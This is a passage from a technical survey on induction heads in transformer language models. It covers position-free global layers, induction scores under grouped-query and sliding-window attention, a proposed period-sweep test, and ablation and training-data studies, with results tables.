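Some hybrids leave rotary embeddings out of their global layers, which is called NoPE (no position encoding). The attention score is then $q_i^\top k_j$, so the same key gets the same score at any distance from the query. This suits an induction head, which finds its target by content, as long as local layers with rotary embeddings still mark each position with the token before it.

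Qiao and colleagues tried this in their hybrid with a 128-token window. The results below are for the 477-million-parameter model on texts of about 16,000 tokens.

| Task | With rotary embeddings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight needle tests | 65.9% | 82.3% |
| Finding all the values stored under one key | 44.1% | 85.5% |
| Answering about several keys at once | 42.1% | 82.5% |
| Following chains of variable assignments | 4.7% | 0.9% |
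| Finding the most frequent words | 35.0% | 0.5% |

Retrieval improved greatly, while ordinary loss and performance on short tasks barely changed. The average needle score also rose in the 104-million-parameter model, from 49.6% to 67.8%. After further training on 32,000-token texts, the larger model kept a smaller advantage, 70.4% compared with 60.2%.

But the change almost eliminated the model's ability to find the most frequent words. This ability also fell in the smaller model and after the longer training. This is odd, because the frequency of a word doesn't depend on where it occurs. So the finding that NoPE helps "long-context performance" is mostly about retrieval. Qiao and colleagues didn't trace retrieval heads in these models, so it is unclear whether removing rotary embeddings produces more of them, makes them form earlier or just makes the existing ones more accurate.

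A global head without position encoding has no direct way to prefer the latest of several equally good matches. If *red* was followed by *kite* early in a text and by *balloon* much later, an induction head that matches only *red* gives both continuations equal weight. Rotary embeddings would let it favour the more recent one. The model could still learn another way to mark which came later. Liu and colleagues found that hybrids without position encoding in their global layers also did better on BABILong, a benchmark that involves keeping track of changing facts, both within and beyond the 4,000-token length of the training texts.

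Attention without positions has another problem on very long texts, because the number of competing tokens grows with the text's length. Suppose the right token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The right token gets 84% of the attention among 4,096 others, but only 25% among 65,536. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by the logarithm of the text's length, with the training length as the base. For a training length of 4,096 and a text of 65,536 tokens, that factor is $\log 65{,}536 / \log 4{,}096 = 4/3$, which raises the right token's share from 25% to 90%.

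Liu and colleagues also varied the share of attention heads without position encoding, this time by mixing heads with and without it in each layer. One head without position encoding for every three with it usually worked best, and a larger share of heads without it worsened performance on long texts. They suggest that a minority of heads without position encoding find the relevant text, while the more numerous heads with it filter out noise.

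## What an induction score shows in grouped and windowed models

Researchers usually start with each head's induction score when they study whether windows push induction heads into particular layers or whether shared keys change them. A high score alone doesn't show that a head is an induction head or that the model's in-context learning depends on it, though researchers often infer both. Those conclusions also require the head to raise the probability of the token it finds, work at the distances that matter, do the same on ordinary text, and be hard to replace. GQA and SWA complicate some of these steps in the argument, but others were already doubtful in models with MHA.

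### High-scoring heads in Gemma 2 and GPT-Neo

Neither architecture changes how the score is calculated. Each query head still gets its own score, and a local head has zeros in part of its attention pattern.

Gemma-2-2B has both shared keys and windows. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) scored all 208 of the model's query heads. Head 0 of layer 15 (L15H0) scored highest, at 0.94 out of 1, so a model with both changes can contain a head with an almost perfect induction pattern. Adler and colleagues also count L17H3 (0.37), L22H4 (0.35) and L4H4 (0.33) as induction heads. They found these three in a list of fifteen heads ranked by a different measure, so Gemma may have other heads with scores between 0.37 and 0.94.

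Two of the four heads must be local. Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers, so layers 4 and 22 are one type and layers 15 and 17 are the other. Its released configuration starts with a local layer, as Gemma 3's does, so L4H4 and L22H4 are the local heads. Half of all the layers are local, so we would expect two of the four heads to be local if windows had no effect on where induction heads form. The scores are similar for both types. L17H3, which can attend to the whole text, scores 0.37, and L22H4, which can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, scores 0.35. A test sequence of a few hundred tokens fits inside that window.

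GPT-Neo-125M, an older model with MHA, looks different. It also alternates global and local layers, but starts with a global one, and its local window is 256 tokens. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists the model's five highest-scoring heads as L6H1, L6H6, L8H0, L8H1 and L8H8, which are all in global layers. Wang's test repeats blocks of 128 random tokens, a distance that fits within the local window, so local heads could have scored just as well. But the five heads occupy only two layers, and two layers picked at random from the model's twelve would both be global about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that induction heads tend to be in global layers.

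Gemma 2's windows are much larger, so Qiao and colleagues' explanation of slow retrieval heads predicts a contrast like this one. However, the two models also differ in size, training data and position encoding, and the two lists of heads were chosen differently.

### What the head writes

An attention score measures where a head attends, but an induction head also has to copy the token it attends to. In the larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, some heads attend to the right token and then lower its logit. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that an attention score is enough to identify induction heads, because many less relevant heads also copy well. That is a good reason not to rely on a copying score alone, but it doesn't establish that an attention score is enough.

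In GQA, a head that copies and a head that suppresses can share the same keys and values, so each query head is worth checking separately. The logit contribution that Gema and colleagues use for retrieval heads would also work on repeated random tokens. The token an induction head should attend to would be both the source and the correct answer. The average contribution over the repeat is positive for a head that copies and negative for one that suppresses. Later layers may change the effect, so an average near zero doesn't prove the head is useless.

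Medium scores are harder to interpret than high ones. In GPT-2, Adler and colleagues measured induction scores of 0.15 to 0.45 for name movers, heads that copy the correct name in the name-tracking task. Three of the four heads they classify as induction heads in Gemma 2 score within that range. These three may well be induction heads, but the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them from heads that do some other kind of copying.

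Researchers also choose different cut-offs. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) sets its cut-off at the bend in the curve of sorted scores, but always drops heads below 0.1 and keeps those above 0.3. Under this rule, all four of the Gemma heads would count as induction heads, although L15H0 scores almost three times as high as L4H4. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring heads. Counts of induction heads in two models are comparable only if they use the same rule.

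### Sweeping the repetition period across the window

Both of those papers repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens. A period of 50 tokens is too short to separate local heads from global ones, even with gpt-oss's window of 128 tokens. Repeating the test at many periods $P$, some shorter and some longer than the window size $w$, solves this.

Simply repeating a longer and longer sequence would work, but it changes several things at once:

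- The text becomes longer, so more tokens compete for the head's attention.
- The matching stretch before each token becomes longer, which can make a match easier to recognise.
- Random tokens start to recur by chance. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, a given token has roughly an 8% chance of appearing again.

A model's length limit can also prevent the usual test from reaching past the attention window. Gemma 2 accepts 8,192 tokens, and its window is 4,096 tokens. Testing past the window would take a start token and two copies of a 4,097-token sequence, which is 8,195 tokens.

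A short block with filler between its two copies avoids these problems. For a model with $w = 1{,}024$, such as Gemma 3, the text could consist of

1. a start token,
2. $4{,}096 - P$ random filler tokens,
3. a block of 64 random tokens,
4. $P - 64$ more filler tokens,
5. the same block again.

The tokens in the filler and the first block should all be different. The text is always 4,161 tokens long and ends with the second block. For every token in the second block except the last, the test records how much attention each head gives to the token $P-1$ positions back. It leaves out the last token because the token after its earlier copy is usually filler. Averaging these values over a few dozen texts gives one score per head and period.

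Suppose the target gets an attention score of 10 before the softmax and every other visible token gets 0. A local head always has 1,024 visible tokens, and a global head has about 4,130.

| Repetition period $P$ | Local induction head | Global induction head |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96% | 84% |
| 512 | 96% | 84% |
| 1,023 | 96% | 84% |
| 1,024 | 96% | 84% |
| 1,025 | 0% | 84% |
| 2,048 | 0% | 84% |
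| 4,096 | 0% | 84% |

The local head scores higher at short periods because fewer tokens compete with the target. At the edge of the window, its score drops suddenly and completely. If the drop comes one step later than expected, the model's code probably counts the current token in addition to the window. The sweep can also confirm which layers are local without relying on the model's documentation.

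In the usual design, where the whole sequence repeats, the same hypothetical global head's score would fall from 99.6% at a period of 64 tokens to 78% at a period of 4,096. The fall comes entirely from the larger number of competing tokens, though a researcher might conclude that the head works less well over long distances.

Real curves won't be quite as flat as the table, because rotary embeddings can make a match depend on distance. Some evidence suggests that this effect is small for induction heads. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* finds that, in all four models it examines, the ten strongest induction heads are among the heads whose weights depend least on rotary position (the lowest 7% to 30%). This finding is about the weights, and a sweep would test whether it holds in the heads' behaviour.

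A *global* head's score could also drop near the edge of the window if the head belongs to the position-based circuit seen in GPT-2 and the earlier head in that circuit is local. The earlier head needs a window of $P+1$, so the longest period that works is 1,023. The score of a global head that gets its information from a previous-token head would not drop there.

Researchers should record the loss on the second block along with the score. If the loss stays low at a period of 2,048, something in the model still copies from beyond the window, even though every local head scores 0. Removing the high-scoring local heads at periods of 512 and 2,048 would then provide a useful control that isn't available in a model with full attention. At 2,048 the local heads can't attend to the target, so any damage comes from losing their other functions or from disrupting a relay through tokens still in view.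 The additional damage at 512 is a better estimate of what their induction contributes.

### How often the heads act on ordinary text

A sweep still uses random tokens, and a head that performs perfectly on those may do very little on ordinary text. Adler and colleagues compared each head's output in Gemma-2-2B with a prediction based on the head's average behaviour and the mix of tokens in the passage. On individual passages of web text, L15H0, the strongest induction head, ranked 203rd of 208 heads by how far its output departed from the prediction, so it seems to do little until text repeats.

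GPT-2's induction heads behave the same way. They were in the most predictable third of heads on ordinary web text. When the researchers presented a passage twice in a row, four of these heads departed from the prediction by 0.48 to 0.64 more than before (on a scale from 0 to 2), the largest increases of any heads in the model. GPT-2 has neither shared keys nor windows, so this isn't an effect of the newer architecture.

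*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that when Mistral-7B, a GQA model, processes prose, less than 2% of its attention goes to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The texts were 2,048 tokens long, so Mistral's original window of 4,096 tokens would have made no difference.

The paper also finds that nearly all heads with a strong preference for such tokens attend to them more when a longer stretch of text matches. The usual score mostly reflects long matches, because when a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats, the match is already ten tokens long by the tenth token of the repeat. In prose, a match is often only one or two tokens long, so a head that needs several matching tokens would score highly but rarely act on prose. Reporting the score separately for the first few positions of the repeat would show whether a head needs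 a long match.

But 2% of the attention could still matter a great deal. Most tokens are predictable without copying, but the few that aren't may depend on these heads. Researchers have to remove the heads to find out whether they do.

### Removing induction heads from grouped models

Crosbie and Shutova provided early direct evidence from two models with GQA, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored all query heads for induction on 50 random tokens repeated four times. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. They then removed the highest-scoring 1% or 3% of heads, about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024.

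To remove a head, they replaced its activations with averages recorded on 500 texts. They treated each query head separately. Their highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B, for example, is head 30 of layer 15, which must be a query head because each layer has only eight KV heads. Removing query heads separately avoids the main uncertainty about Venkatesh's induction counts, where one ablation probably removed a whole group. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

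The models had to learn a rule from examples. In one task, they labeled four-letter sequences by whether they repeat two letters, as in X H X H. In another, they sorted pairs of words into four classes, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels were meaningless words like "Foo" and "Bar", so the models couldn't infer the answers from the labels' meanings. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first task and 25% on the second.

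| Model and task | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters (10 examples) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs (20 examples) | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters (10 examples) | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs (20 examples) | 77.3% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

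Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced Llama's accuracy on the letter task to 59.7%, compared with 85.9% when random heads were removed. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective, removing 1% of Llama's heads cut that improvement by 63.8% when they were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were random. In one exception, a hate speech task, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

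For the blocked-patterns column, Crosbie and Shutova used a more precise intervention: they kept the heads in place but prevented them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar earlier in the prompt. This did about as much damage as removing the heads, and more in InternLM2-20B.

However, the blocked tokens included the labels of all the earlier examples. Blocking them would also impair any head that uses those labels to identify the task, whether or not it does induction. The experiment therefore shows that these heads need to attend to the examples' labels and separators, but not that they copy by matching.

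In these tasks, some high-scoring heads match categories as well as exact tokens. When the model reads a fruit it hasn't seen before, these heads attend to the animals that followed other fruits. A score on random tokens can't measure this, because random tokens have no useful categories.

Crosbie and Shutova show that in two GQA models, heads chosen by induction score matter far more for learning from examples than random heads in the same layers. They had no MHA model for comparison, and they say it remains unclear how GQA affects the circuits or whether it changes how induction heads form.

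### Doubts that also apply to multi-head attention

Yin and Steinhardt at first got a similar result in their MHA models. When they kept function-vector heads in place, the difference between induction heads and random heads disappeared in the larger models. In most of the models, the average induction head had a higher function-vector score than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

The same could be true of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed. Repeating their experiment on Llama-3-8B while keeping the top function-vector heads would show how much of the damage remains. If most of the damage disappeared, there would be no reason to attribute that to GQA, since the same thing happens in models without GQA.

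Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. A head with a high induction score at an early checkpoint may therefore do a different job by the end of training.

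Even exact copying often continues after the highest-scoring heads are removed. Wang measured how much the loss falls between the first and second copies of a random sequence, then removed the top five induction heads in each of six MHA models. Wang also used the models' weights to group strongly connected heads, and removed the group containing most of the induction heads.

| Model | Copying lost without the five heads | Size of the connected group | Copying lost without the rest of the group | Copying lost without as many random heads as in the group |
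|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8% | 30 | 72.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 4.7% | 47 | 75.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 3.6% | 184 | 102.0% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 25 | 92.1% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 96.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 32 | 100.5% | 63.5% |

(A figure above 100% means the second copy became harder to predict than the first.)

Removing the five heads with the highest induction scores from GPT-2-large raises the loss on the repeated half only from 0.24 to 0.59 nats, still far below the loss of more than 12 nats on the first half. Some of the remaining heads must take over the copying or have been doing it all along. The connected groups include many heads that score too low to make the top five, and removing those heads while keeping the five raises the loss far more. But the groups in the larger models are very big (443 of 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B),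 so this doesn't narrow down the circuit much.

GPT-Neo's 63.7% is the highest figure for five heads, but it is the least informative. Removing 32 random heads from this model destroyed almost as much copying, so the model is evidently fragile in general. Wang treats GPT-Neo as a caveat and not as evidence. For the same reason, we can't use it to show that its global induction heads are especially important.

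Comparing maximum induction scores between models doesn't help much either. Across eight models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.57 between a model's highest induction score and how much it gains from context. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. The paper bases its causal claim on removing heads within a model.

### Raising the score through training

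Another way to test whether induction heads support in-context learning is to change how readily the heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this with Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated which training texts contributed most to forming induction heads, then retrained the models without those texts or with extra copies of them. The selected texts made up at most 10% of the training texts, and many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX.

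Leaving the texts out delayed the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating random texts had little effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads, which Chen and colleagues interpret as direct causal evidence for the link. However, the experiment is stronger evidence that the data affects both than that the heads cause in-context learning. Repetitive texts could teach a model several ways of using context, in which case removing them would affect both the heads and in-context learning without one causing the other.

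*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests a related idea in GQA models with four query heads per KV head and 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Some models were trained only on ordinary text, and others also on short snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. The snippets were frequent at the start of training and became less frequent over time. In the two smaller sizes, they produced high induction scores in earlier layers. They didn't reliably improve learning from examples, and at a billion parameters the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of 19 simple tasks, such as choosing an item from a list.

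The paper then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
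| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models trained with the snippets depended less on their top induction heads, although the snippets were meant to strengthen induction. The paper suggests that early training on copying creates several heads that can copy, so no single head is essential. This would fit the redundancy that Wang found in MHA models.

The difference is less certain than it looks. In the smallest model, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17%, so changes of that size can evidently arise without any connection to induction. At a billion parameters, the ordinary-text model had both the strongest early induction heads and the greatest dependence on them, as one would expect if a high score indicated importance. The mismatch between score and importance is therefore clearest in the two smaller models, where the measurements are also noisier.

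The two training studies conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues tracked their models while induction heads formed, and the altered models eventually reached similar scores. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested its models only at the end of training. Repetitive data could make induction heads and some in-context learning appear sooner without making the finished model better at learning from examples. Tracking induction and in-context learning throughout training, in otherwise identical MHA and GQA models, would test this and show whether sharing keys changes when the heads form.
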